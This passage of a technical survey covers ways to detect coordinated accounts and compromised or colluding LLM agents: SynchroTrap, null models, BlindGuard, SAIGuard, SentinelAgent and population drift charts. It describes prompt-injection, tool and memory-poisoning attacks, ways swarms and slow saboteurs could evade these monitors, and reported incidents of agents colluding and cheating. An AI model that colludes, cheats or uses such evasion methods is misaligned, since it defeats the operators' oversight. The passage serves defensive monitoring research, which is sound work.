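1. Choose a trace that independent people would rarely share, such as the same links, the same images or posts in the same minutes.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. List how often each account used each item, giving popular items less weight.
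4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the pairs.
5. Remove the weak links.
6. Extract the clusters that remain, and inspect them by hand.

Suppose five accounts share links to five pages:

| Account | News story | Blog post 1 | Blog post 2 | Video | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
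| T | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cosine similarity compares two rows of such a table. It is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when the accounts share nothing:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ ÷ (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the two accounts' numbers for page j. For P and Q, the top of the fraction is 1×1 + 3×2 + 2×3 = 13 and the bottom is 14, which gives 0.93. For S and T, the result is 16/17, or 0.94. S and T look slightly more alike than P and Q, even though all they have in common is a news story that everyone shared.

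Weighting corrects this. One common formula multiplies each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts, n is the number that shared the page, and ln is the natural logarithm. The news story gets a weight of 0.69, the blog posts 0.98 each, and the video and the recipe 1.79 each. The similarity of S and T falls to 0.71, the similarity of P and Q stays at 0.93, and R has a similarity of 0.98 with both P and Q. If the analyst removes links below 0.8, only P, Q and R remain connected.

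The cluster could be one operator with three accounts or three fans of the same blog. Timing helps tell these cases apart. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) gives the usual reasoning that many people may share a link, but independent people are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of one another.

Facebook was already using timing in this way. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram. It counts a match when two accounts act on the same object within a set time, such as an hour. The object can be a target, such as a page that both accounts like, or a resource, such as an internet address from which both log in. Similarity over a week is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct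 actions:

similarity = matches ÷ (actions by the first account + actions by the second − matches)

P and Q each shared six links, and at most five can match. If all five matches fell within the same hour, the similarity would be 5/7, or 0.71. If only one did, it would be 1/11, or 0.09. SynchroTrap then removes connections between accounts with low similarity and treats each set of accounts that remains connected as a cluster.

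### What the two methods found

Pacheco and colleagues tried their method on five kinds of trace.

| Trace | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Account names passed between accounts | Accounts that people had checked with Botometer | 7,879 accounts that shared names |
| The same images | Hong Kong protests | 315 of 2,945 accounts, in three clusters |
| The same hashtags in the same order | US midterm elections of 2018 | 1,809 accounts |
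| The same retweets | Campaigns about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation | Clusters for and against, among 11,669 accounts |
| Posts in the same half-hours | Promotion of cryptocurrencies | Clusters among 887,239 accounts |

They plotted precision, the share of clustered accounts that really were coordinated, for three of these cases but gave no overall figure. Precision was high for retweets at every setting they tried. It was low for cryptocurrencies, where many synchronised accounts were coordinating to post spam or advertising about something else, which was not the kind of coordination the researchers were looking for.

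In two of the three cases with bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts had low scores, like those of ordinary people. Pacheco and colleagues concluded that detecting bots is not enough to detect campaigns. The conclusion is sound, but the scores came from Botometer and a lighter version of it, so some of the low-scoring accounts may have been bots that these tools missed.

SynchroTrap worked on a much larger scale. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts, about 88% of which Facebook's other defences had missed. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and put the precision at 99.0% for accounts that liked pages, 99.7% for Instagram follows, and 100% for app installations, photo uploads and logins. At 99.0% precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts flagged for liking pages were innocent.

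The 100% figures may be based on few accounts. Cao and colleagues sorted the checked accounts from app installations into four groups, with shares of 28.6%, 21.4%, 42.9% and 7.1%. These shares match 4, 3, 6 and 1 accounts out of 14, so the sample may have been as small as 14. In that case, 14 correct results out of 14 would be compatible with a true precision of about 81%.

If those shares are roughly right, they also show why judging single accounts works badly. Attackers created only 28.6% of the accounts. They took over another 64% from real people, through malicious software or by tricking the owners, and such accounts can have real friends and years of normal activity.

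Facebook kept false alarms low partly by ignoring clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. It therefore missed small campaigns, and nobody knows how many there were.

### How much similarity chance would produce

Fans and activists can act in unison too. Pacheco and colleagues clustered accounts by the order of the hashtags they used on one day. The largest cluster had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent tweets for stricter gun laws on its users' behalf. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but people may have joined openly because they supported the cause. Share buttons on news sites also produce identical posts from unconnected people.

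One remedy is a null model, which estimates how similar accounts would be if they acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this as future work, and two of them later helped to build one. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, start from a list of every account and every item it shared. Shuffling the items among the accounts leaves each account as active and each item about as popular as before, but destroys any real connection between accounts. For each pair, they draw 100,000 similarities from an approximation of this shuffle. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a similarity at least as high as the real one:

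p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

The correction can make a large difference. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, but the more active pair had one above 0.9, so chance would usually have made those accounts even more alike. Under the null model, two accounts that each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2, while two that each used 500 typically exceeded 0.9. A fixed cut-off would therefore mostly pick out busy accounts.

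Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that platforms had identified, with ordinary accounts for comparison. The best version multiplied a pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results over all of an account's partners. On average, it ranked a random account from the operation above a random ordinary account about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for one from Iran, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

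The data covered 152,000 accounts, but only about 10,000 were active enough for the method to rank. This cutoff removed about half of the operations' own accounts. The null model doesn't account for shared interests, so the method can flag two fans of the same obscure band as coordinated. And if an operation's own posts made a hashtag popular, that popularity is included in the null model's baseline.

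### Choosing what counts as chance

Choosing a null model for timing is also difficult because people can be active at the same moment for several innocent reasons. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four null models on 26 operations and seven kinds of trace. The two simplest keep only the period in which accounts were active and treat all other synchrony as suspicious. A third also keeps each account's daily rhythm. The fourth keeps the rise and fall of each item's popularity, so two people who react to the same viral post don't count as coordinated.

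The choice of model changed the results greatly. Under the simplest model, the operation's signal was strong enough for practical tests to detect in 84% of cases, where a case is one trace in one operation. Under the model that allows for viral items, the figure was 36%, and half of the cases had no measurable signal. That model was probably too strict here, because many items in the data had only two users, whose activity alone defined the item's rise and fall.

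The simpler models were also best at identifying the operations' members, although they wrongly found some synchrony among ordinary accounts. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the data skewed these results. Researchers had selected the ordinary accounts in a way that could make the operations look unusually synchronised, and platforms may have identified only operations that made little effort to hide their timing.

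A dense cluster was poor evidence by itself. Under the daily-rhythm model, theory predicted that no test could be reliable in 51 cases. In 47 of them, a search still found a cluster significantly denser than expected by chance, but the cluster contained more of the operation's accounts than chance would explain in only 15 cases.

The same paper calculates how strong coordination must be before a test can detect it. Each pair of accounts gets the score −ln p − 1, which averages zero when accounts act independently. If k of n accounts are coordinating, the average score within their group must exceed the smaller of two values for a practical test to detect that the group exists:

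√n ÷ (k − 1)  or  √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1))

With 10,000 accounts and a group of 50, the average score has to exceed about 2.04, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.05 for each pair. With a group of 700, it has to exceed only 0.03. The typical p-value is then 0.36, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts, so no single pair would look suspicious.

The test for the larger group adds up the scores of all 50 million pairs, so it is very sensitive to errors in the null model. An error of 0.00014 in every pair's score would produce the same total as the group of 700. The test can also show only that a group exists and can't identify its members.

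In theory, combining four independent traces of equal strength halves the signal needed in each. The gain was smaller in the real operations because most pairs of accounts shared only one or two kinds of trace, and different members of an operation used different kinds. Combining traces even made the members harder to pick out.

### Campaigns run by language models

All these methods need a trace that a campaign's accounts share, and language models make it easy to vary what each account writes. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in January 2026) describes swarms of agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. An operator assigns the goal, so the campaign is not emergent group behaviour, though the agents may work out for themselves how to divide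 the labour.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that suitable slang, realistic profile pictures and irregular posting times can get past detectors that look for synchrony. They give reasons for this forecast but report no test of it. Varied text would defeat a search for identical posts and would probably weaken measures of similar wording.

Neither the five case studies by Pacheco and colleagues nor SynchroTrap used the wording of posts to detect coordination. Pacheco and colleagues expected campaigns to paraphrase posts with language models, and chose hashtag order as a trace partly because they thought paraphrasing would leave the hashtags unchanged. An operator can now easily remove that trace by telling agents to vary their hashtags or leave them out. Newly generated pictures would likewise defeat a search for shared images.

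The target is harder to disguise. A campaign to promote a page has to send people to that page, however each post is worded. Cao and colleagues call this a mission constraint. It should still hold for paid promotion of a product or account, but it is weaker for a campaign meant only to spread doubt about an election authority, because its agents can refer to hundreds of different news stories.

Timing probably lies somewhere in between. Spreading actions over a longer period makes them harder to match, but Cao and colleagues point out that it also costs more and can mean missing a customer's deadline. Agents that stay in a community for months have no such deadline. Cao and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how many accounts can act on one target without detection, but for a week divided into hours, that limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to offer much reassurance.

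*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) suggests that a campaign may not need visible contact between its members. In its experiment, agents promoted a political candidate and a shared hashtag on a simulated social network. Agents with minimal information about their teammates coordinated almost as strongly as agents that discussed strategy together. A communication graph could therefore miss most of the coordination, but a network built from shared hashtags or targets might still show it.

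Schroeder and colleagues recommend such simulations for testing detectors, along with monitors that run continuously on live traffic. In a simulation, researchers know which agents belong to the campaign, so they can measure false alarms. However, a detector could do well just by recognising the model behind the simulated agents. Real campaigns can also imitate grassroots movements, whose activity often comes in bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that the two are difficult to tell apart.

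### Agents inside one organisation

A company that runs its own agents doesn't need a bot score, because it knows that every account is automated. It also knows who launched each agent and what task it has. If its logs distinguish the agents, it can rule out hijacked accounts and hidden owners more easily than a social network can. On OpenAI's package server, many agents shared one login, so the logs did not distinguish them.

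Linking accounts by a shared trace carries over well to AI agents, especially when the trace is a target that nobody assigned. Discounting popular items also carries over well. If every agent installs the same software package, the download is not evidence of coordination, but two isolated agents that open the same obscure directory deserve attention.

Null models should work better inside a company than on social media. An operator can run copies of its agents on the same tasks in isolation and measure how alike they are, whereas researchers cannot rerun an election debate with the fans kept apart. The isolated runs would account for shared training and similar tasks, which shuffling cannot do. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same name for a code branch, about 35% of all pairs matched. Among people, such a match would be strong evidence of contact, but a baseline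 from isolated runs would show the operator that it was ordinary for these agents.

This comparison has to be repeated for each new model and type of task. It is never exact, which rules out tests that add up tiny differences over millions of pairs. It is safer to look for repeated matches on rare, unassigned targets, as with the four Moltbook accounts that kept appearing under the same posts.

Several of SynchroTrap's assumptions fail for AI agents inside a company. It relies on ordinary users behaving differently from one another, but copies of one model often behave alike. On Facebook, a shared internet address suggests that accounts have the same operator, but a company's agents all have the same operator and often share its machines. Attackers on Facebook also had to pay for accounts and computers, while agents in a company's own evaluation already have both.

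The thresholds do not carry over to agent swarms either. Only 76 agents had posted on OpenAI's July board six hours after its first message, so a minimum cluster size of 200 would have excluded them. SynchroTrap's weekly analysis also took about 15 hours to run, which is fast enough for a campaign that lasts for weeks but far too slow to catch the cheating in DeepMind's swarm.

A company running AI agents can accept more false alarms than Facebook could, in return for faster detection. Facebook risked shutting out real people, so it required very high precision and often began by asking suspicious accounts to solve a CAPTCHA. Pausing a harmless agent for ten minutes wastes only some computing time, unless the detector pauses so many agents that the work stops.

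## Anomaly detectors built on the message graph of AI agent teams

Some detectors were designed from the start for teams of language-model agents. Most of them start with a communication graph and look for the agent that differs from the others. Their main purpose is to find agents that an attacker has compromised, for example by planting false instructions, which is a different problem from detecting emergent coordination. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists emergent behaviour as one of six kinds of anomaly between agents, alongside security, trust, communication, termination and badly specified tasks, but the published tests of these detectors deal almost entirely with security.

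### From a conversation to a score

An operator who sets up a team knows which agents can message which others. Software stores this as a table A, where A_ij = 1 if agent i receives messages from agent j and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually test four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, and random links.

This table doesn't show what the agents are doing, so most of the detectors also use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from an agent's latest response. Responses with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. Each additional layer adds information from agents one link further away.

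Suppose agents A, B, C and D form a chain, with two-number embeddings. A, B and D give the same answer and have the embedding (1, 0), while C has been compromised and has (0, 1). C has a cosine similarity of 0 to the average of its neighbours B and D, which is (1, 0), but D also has a similarity of 0 to its only neighbour, C. Comparing each agent with the whole team's average, (0.75, 0.25), distinguishes C from D, because the similarity is 0.95 for D and 0.32 for C.

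Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, use all three kinds of information. For each agent, BlindGuard joins its own embedding, a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the team into one long list. A small neural network turns this list into a new set of numbers, zᵢ. The anomaly score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1/N) Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where N is the number of agents, sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over every agent j in the team. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score.

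BlindGuard learns only from recordings of normal teams. To imitate an attack, Miao and colleagues pick some agents at random and shift each one's embedding in a random direction by 0.8 times its length. They train the network to give unaltered agents outputs that are similar to each other and unlike those of altered agents. Results change little for shifts between 0.3 and 0.8 times the embedding's length, but at 0.03 BlindGuard did barely better than guessing on one of the two tests.

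After a round of messages, BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts all their links. This adds only about two seconds to a three-round conversation that takes about half a minute.

### Detection rates when three of eight agents are compromised

In the standard test, eight agents discuss the same question after researchers have compromised three of them. Prompt injection instructs the compromised agents to argue for a wrong answer. A tool attack plants text meant to make agents misuse a tool, for example to steal data. Memory poisoning puts false information in an agent's stored records.

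Unlike BlindGuard, G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns from examples in which the attackers are labelled. It computes embeddings for the messages on each link as well as for the agents. XG-Guard, introduced in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), learns only from normal teams, like BlindGuard. It examines individual words as well as whole responses, and scores each agent by its distance from the average of the current discussion.

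Pan and colleagues compared all three by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random compromised agent above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results averaged over six tests and four layouts. The last two columns are estimates because the paper does not report detection or false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Average AUC | Compromised agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged |
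|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 98.6% | 98% | 1% |
| XG-Guard | 95.5% | 94% | 3% |
| BlindGuard | 78.2% | 73% | 16% |

The estimates assume that Pan and colleagues calculated AUC after labelling the top three agents in each team as attackers. The published values fit this assumption well, because nearly all fall on steps of 0.44 percentage points, which is the spacing this method would produce with 60 test runs. The detection rate is then (AUC − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, and the false-alarm rate is 0.75 × (1 − AUC).

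The detector was told how many attackers to look for, which improves all these figures. In ordinary operation a team usually has no attackers, so a rule that always flags three agents would usually raise three false alarms per team. If one team in 100 were under attack, the rule would flag 300 agents across the 100 teams, and at most three of them would be compromised. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on teams without attackers and found that the teams' answers were about as accurate as before, so cutting links did little harm on easy questions. They did not report a false-alarm rate for this test, or for the fixed threshold they tried in place of flagging the top three.

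G-Safeguard's lead depends on having been trained on the same kind of attack. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injections and tested it on memory poisoning, its AUC was 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. For emergent behaviour, there would usually be no labelled examples to train on.

In tests on larger teams, the attack success rate is the share of agents that end up giving wrong answers or misbehaving. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams of eight and applied it to teams of 20 to 80. In the team of 65, G-Safeguard reduced the rate after three rounds from 51% to 12%. BlindGuard reduced it from 21% to 4% in a team of 50.

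A detector can lower the attack success rate without finding the right agents. Miao and colleagues describe a star-shaped team in which BlindGuard flagged the innocent agent at the centre. The outer agents were linked only to that agent, so cutting it off stopped the false answer from spreading, and the mistake counted as a successful defence.

### Simulating a message before delivery

BlindGuard, XG-Guard and G-Safeguard all wait until an agent has responded, which is too late if the response has leaked a password. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check messages before delivering them. SAIGuard needs the communication graph, each agent's role, memory, tools and past interactions, and the incoming message. It works in five steps:

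1. Turn the agents' information and the message into embeddings, and attach the message to its recipient.
2. Run a graph neural network with two layers, each standing for one round of communication. This estimates how the message would affect the team without running the agents themselves.
3. Combine the agents' simulated states into one state for the team.
4. Try to reconstruct all these states with a second network that has learned only from normal runs. Unfamiliar states should produce larger errors.
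5. Hold the message if the error for any agent, or for the team, is above a threshold.

SAIGuard blocks harmful messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, SAIGuard prompts the sender to write it again.

The threshold comes from errors in normal runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the errors from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the rule resembles an alarm at three standard deviations. A few extreme values affect the MAD much less than they would an ordinary average.

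Shi and colleagues cite a six-agent pilot to argue for simulating the whole team. After an attack on one agent, no agent's state differed from normal by more than 3%, but the combined state differed by 52%. This is a single example, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how the states are combined. If the combined state is a plain average, a gap this large is possible only when the agents' normal states largely cancel out.

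In the main tests, again with eight agents and three attacks, the average attack success rate was 35% with no defence, 20% with BlindGuard, 17% with both G-Safeguard and XG-Guard, and 5% with SAIGuard. The tests covered prompt injection, tool attacks, memory poisoning and tampering with messages in transit. Some of SAIGuard's lead probably comes from acting earlier rather than recognising attacks better, since it can replace a harmful instruction before any agent responds to it.

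In tests on memory poisoning, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. If three in eight of the test messages were harmful, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 91% of its alarms would be false if only one message in 1,000 were harmful.

Larger teams would make this worse, because one agent above the threshold is enough to hold a message. If normal errors follow a bell curve and are independent, each comparison has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm. A team of eight requires nine comparisons, so a harmless message has a 1.2% chance of being held. For 80 agents the chance is about 10%, and for 1,200 it is about 80%. Shi and colleagues tested teams of up to 80 but reported only attack success rates, so the effect of team size on false alarms is unknown. An operator could raise the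 threshold for large teams but would then miss more attacks.

### Checking points, links and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies without using a graph neural network or training a new model. It builds a graph from execution traces, the records that monitoring software makes while the agents run. The points in this graph are tools as well as agents, and the links are tool calls as well as messages.

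Before the team starts, a language model reads the configuration and lists what each agent should do, what it might do wrong, and which sequences of steps an attacker could exploit. Security experts then correct the list. During the run, SentinelAgent makes three kinds of check:

- **Points:** Is an agent using a tool it has no permission for, or has someone manipulated its instructions? Fixed rules check permissions, and a safety model checks the text.
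- **Links:** Does a message contain planted instructions, or lead the recipient away from its task? Another safety model checks this.
- **Paths:** Does the sequence of steps match a known attack, even if each step looked acceptable?

When a path looks suspicious, SentinelAgent rechecks its points and links with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person. He et al. considered treating every unexpected path as an attack, but judged this would cause too many false alarms.

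SentinelAgent was tested on two small systems. The first was an email assistant with three agents. One attack email asked the assistant to forward a message containing a malicious link, and it did. Another asked what the user was doing at that moment, and the assistant checked the calendar and replied that he was at dinner with his wife. The second system was Microsoft's Magentic-One, with a coordinator and three specialised agents. A text file claimed that the only way to see its contents was to run it as a program. After the user confirmed, an agent ran it and uploaded a private file to an outside server.

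He et al. report that SentinelAgent detected all three attacks, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. They also say the system can detect collusion, although in all three cases an outsider misled the agents.

### How much the text contributes

All of these detectors use text as well as graph structure. BlindGuard, XG-Guard, G-Safeguard and SAIGuard convert the text into numbers before using the graph, while SentinelAgent uses language models to read it. People don't have to read the text themselves, but the detectors need access to it.

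Researchers often measure the value of a component through an ablation, in which they remove it and repeat the test. The published ablations of BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard never remove all the text and keep the graph. They do include some tests in the other direction:

| Detector and test | What the researchers removed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard, prompt injection | The graph and the trained network | AUC 79% | AUC 70% |
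| BlindGuard, memory poisoning | The graph and the trained network | AUC 75% | AUC 73% |
| XG-Guard, average of six tests | Word-level text | AUC 95% | AUC 87% |
| SAIGuard, memory poisoning | Simulation over the graph | F1 98.7% | F1 96.0% |

Simply comparing the raw embeddings retained most of BlindGuard's performance. In teams with random links, this detected prompt injections better than the full system did, with an AUC of 78% against 75%, although Miao and colleagues describe the raw embeddings as consistently inferior.

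XG-Guard's results also suggest that the layout had little influence. When XG-Guard ran without word-level text, its AUC on any given test varied by less than 0.4 percentage points across the chain, tree, star and random layouts.

Context from other agents can still help. In another ablation, Miao and colleagues removed the neighbours' and the team's averages from BlindGuard's trained network, and performance dropped severely. But those averages are computed from text, so the result doesn't show that the pattern of links is informative.

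Structure alone could hardly have revealed a compromised agent in these tests. The researchers fixed who could write to whom, and a compromised agent kept the same links and responded as often as before, changing only what it wrote. If BlindGuard gave every agent the same embedding, each agent's own numbers and its team average would be the same as every other agent's. Any remaining difference would come from an agent's place in the layout, which has nothing to do with whether it is compromised. The tests therefore can't show whether metadata would reveal a team whose contacts do change, as they did on OpenAI's message boards.

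SentinelAgent's permission checks come closest to using only metadata, since they need just the names of the agent and the tool. They would not have been enough in the email case because, as He et al. note, both attacks shared a path with legitimate work. SentinelAgent therefore had to examine what the agents wrote and which details they passed to the tools.

### When the objector is the outlier

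Pan and colleagues state that XG-Guard assumes most agents in a discussion are harmless, so the average represents normal behaviour. BlindGuard's score depends on the same assumption. Detection based on this assumption works with three attackers among eight agents, but it can fail badly when most of the group has joined the attack.

Suppose eight agents split into those that have joined a scheme and those that object, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two agents on the same side and 0.3 between any two on opposite sides. BlindGuard's formula also includes each agent's similarity to itself, which is 1.

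| Agents that have joined | Average similarity of a joiner | Average similarity of an objector | Highest anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 0.54 | 0.69 | Joiners |
| 4 of 8 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Tie |
| 7 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.39 | Objector |
| 8 of 8 | 0.91 | – | Tie |

If seven of eight agents join in, BlindGuard would flag the lone objector first and cut its links, silencing the only agent warning the others. If all eight join in, no agent stands out, whatever they are doing. On OpenAI's July board, where over 90% of the established agents joined the attack, a detector of this kind would have rated the few that stayed out as most anomalous.

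Objectors can stand out even when the cheaters are a minority, as they were in DeepMind's mathematics swarm. A warning about cheating would look off-topic among messages about proofs.

On a question about whether a pupil would have to hand in his homework, Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could flag honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style and miss malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts. They also tested a form of collusion in which one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant as a decoy while the others stayed subtle. BlindGuard still limited the damage, but most of the agents in that test were honest.

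The average meant to represent normal discussion can be unreliable even when attackers are not a majority. XG-Guard normally weights its word-level score by how well it agrees with the score for whole responses. When Pan and colleagues replaced this weighting with a simple average of the two scores, AUC on tool attacks fell from 99% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. They attribute such failures to the attackers' wording distorting the normal-discussion average.

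G-Safeguard compares agents with labelled examples, so a dishonest majority need not mislead it in the same way. In one of its tests, 76% of agents in an unprotected team gave wrong answers after three rounds, compared with 32% in a protected one. But G-Safeguard had been intervening since the early rounds, when fewer agents were affected. The test shows that it can slow the spread, but not whether it would recognise the problem if switched on after most agents had changed.

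SAIGuard and SentinelAgent are better suited to this situation because they compare the team with a standard from outside the current group. SAIGuard uses recordings of normal runs, and SentinelAgent uses written rules and known attack paths. Both could in principle detect a change across the whole team, but nobody has tested either on a change that involves nearly every agent. SAIGuard would also need clean recordings, which OpenAI's package server could hardly have supplied because most of its recorded activity was cheating.

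An operator can still use detectors that compare agents with their peers by treating an outlier as a reason to examine the group. If one agent in eight disagrees with the rest, a person or a separate model can read both sides before disconnecting any agent.

### Counts and contact maps for cloud customers

AWS recommends a simpler version to its cloud customers. It suggests tracking message rates, response delays and errors for each pair of agents, as well as how often each workflow runs. It also recommends mapping which agents actually contact each other and raising an alert when this map differs from the documented one. Customers can also schedule log searches for agents that take instructions from unexpected sources, get into loops or try to reach resources outside their task.

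Nearly all of this works with metadata alone. The main exception is a second layer that scores how well the agents work, including whether they choose the right tools. AWS suggests a falling score could give a warning before the coordination itself looks unusual.

The AWS guidance cites no test, detection rate or false-alarm rate, and AWS sells the monitoring services it recommends. The experiments with BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard don't support the guidance either. Message counts and contacts stayed the same during most of the attacks in those experiments, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed them.

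The incidents indirectly support using the contact map, at least where agents should have no contact. They give less support for using message rates. Errors per pair could reveal two agents that have started to interfere with each other's work, but the monitor must first identify them as a pair.

### The links missing from the graph

All these detectors need a record of the links between agents, and that record normally covers only official channels. For OpenAI's July agents, the official communication graph would have been about 1,200 unconnected points. The agents' message board ran through a package server, so a tool that monitored only direct messages between agents would have missed it.

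BlindGuard could still compare the text of unconnected agents with the population average, but the result would mean much less. In the tests, all eight agents discussed the same question, so an unusual response was informative. OpenAI's agents were working on hundreds of different tasks, and their responses would have differed for that reason alone. The operator would first have to group agents by task, and even then would be looking for odd text rather than the channel. Measures of drift across the whole population could show that something had changed, but not which agents were linked.

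SentinelAgent has an advantage here because its graph includes tools. But the package server would have appeared as one tool linked to many agents, which is what an operator expects. The graph becomes useful only if it also shows individual files and directories, so that it connects agents that open the same obscure file or directory.

This turns the communication graph into something close to a coordination network. It requires logs that identify each sandbox and cover every service that agents can write to, including those not usually thought of as message channels. For services outside the company, an operator can log the connection but not necessarily which file an agent opened.

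## Statistics for a whole population of agents: drift, shared information and hidden coalitions

Detectors that compare each agent with its peers can fail once most of the group has changed. An alternative is to compute a statistic over the whole population. Researchers have proposed statistics that test whether a population has drifted from its earlier behaviour, whether some agents' internal states have become linked, and whether a group carries information that no member carries alone. These methods need very different kinds of access, and all of them can wrongly flag agents as being in contact when they are only similar.

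### Measuring drift with standard questions

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitor a population by repeatedly asking every agent the same questions. Software turns each answer into an embedding and averages repeated answers to the same question. With M questions, agent a at time t is then described by a table X_a(t) with M rows. The distance between agent a at time t and agent b at time s is

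D = ‖X_a(t) − X_b(s)‖ ÷ M

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. A technique called multidimensional scaling then draws a map in which every agent at every time is a point, and the distances between points are as close as possible to D. Helm and colleagues call this map the temporal data kernel perspective space. They then measure how much the whole cloud of points differs between times and apply scaling again, which gives the population a single number at each time, φ(t).

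Suppose three agents answer one question and each embedding is a single number. At 10:00 their values are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and at 11:00 they are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Comparing each agent with its peers at 11:00 would not reveal the shift, because no agent stands out. But every value has risen by 0.8, so φ(t) would change.

The last step is a control chart, which raises an alarm when φ(t) leaves the range μ ± kσ. The average μ and standard deviation σ come from a reference period, and k sets the sensitivity.

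People see only the chart and don't have to read the agents' messages. However, the monitor has to question agents while they work, and it can detect only changes that affect their answers. One sample question is who wrote the Declaration of Independence, which an agent that had joined the July attack would presumably have answered the same way as before.

### A population with no fixed baseline

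Agents that are working properly also change over time. In Helm and colleagues' main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini stored facts in memory and asked one another about 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of these changed over time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, while agents that updated their memories did much better.

A chart with limits fixed during steps 100 to 300 later raised repeated false alarms. Helm and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive chart, which recalculates its limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. It raised few false alarms.

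They then turned one of the five agents into a saboteur. From step 400, it answered questions with a planted phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When it reached that rate within ten steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When the increase took 800 steps, φ(t) stayed mostly within the limits, and the other agents' accuracy slowly fell lower than it had after the sudden attack.

For example, suppose φ(t) normally has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 0.001 at each step. After 10,000 steps the mean has risen by ten standard deviations, but it is never more than about 0.1 above the average of the previous 200 steps. The chance of an alarm at each step, with k = 3, rises only from 0.27% to 0.28%. A cumulative sum with the same moving reference does no better, because it adds up only the excess above half a standard deviation.

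An adaptive chart can also stop flagging a sudden change that persists. If φ(t) jumps by four standard deviations and stays there, the first reading will probably trigger an alarm. But the new readings then enter the reference period and increase its average and spread. Within ten steps, the upper limit rises above the new level. An operator should therefore keep flagged readings out of the baseline until someone has explained them.

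Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift the population by a limited amount with almost no increase in alarms. Fixed limits avoid this weakness but produce false alarms after any large legitimate change. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems. Their proof assumes that normal readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, but they acknowledge that this was not true even in their own simulation.

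In larger simulations, a simple program stood in for the language model. With 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents, each linked to about 999 others, 57% of the honest agents ended up with the planted phrase in memory. The chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without saboteurs. The test setup made detection easier, because the monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents that always included a saboteur. A random panel would have included one only about 10% of the time.

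Agents that develop emergent behaviour are not usually trying to drift slowly. The cheating in DeepMind's mathematics swarm spread in 27 minutes, which is closer to a sudden attack than to slow drift. Difficulty detecting slow drift matters more in training runs that last for weeks, such as those in which OpenAI's agents gradually probed further out of bounds.

The time needed to build a baseline is a more immediate problem. With one check an hour, a baseline of 200 readings takes more than eight days, longer than the whole July incident at Hugging Face. With a check every ten minutes from the first agents' start on 7 July, the baseline would have been complete at about 06:00 on 9 July, when the message board was already busy. Asking 100 agents 50 questions each every ten minutes also produces 720,000 answers a day. Helm and colleagues drew their maps after each simulation had ended, using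 data from every step, so a live monitor would first have to fix the map's coordinates.

### Mutual information between two agents

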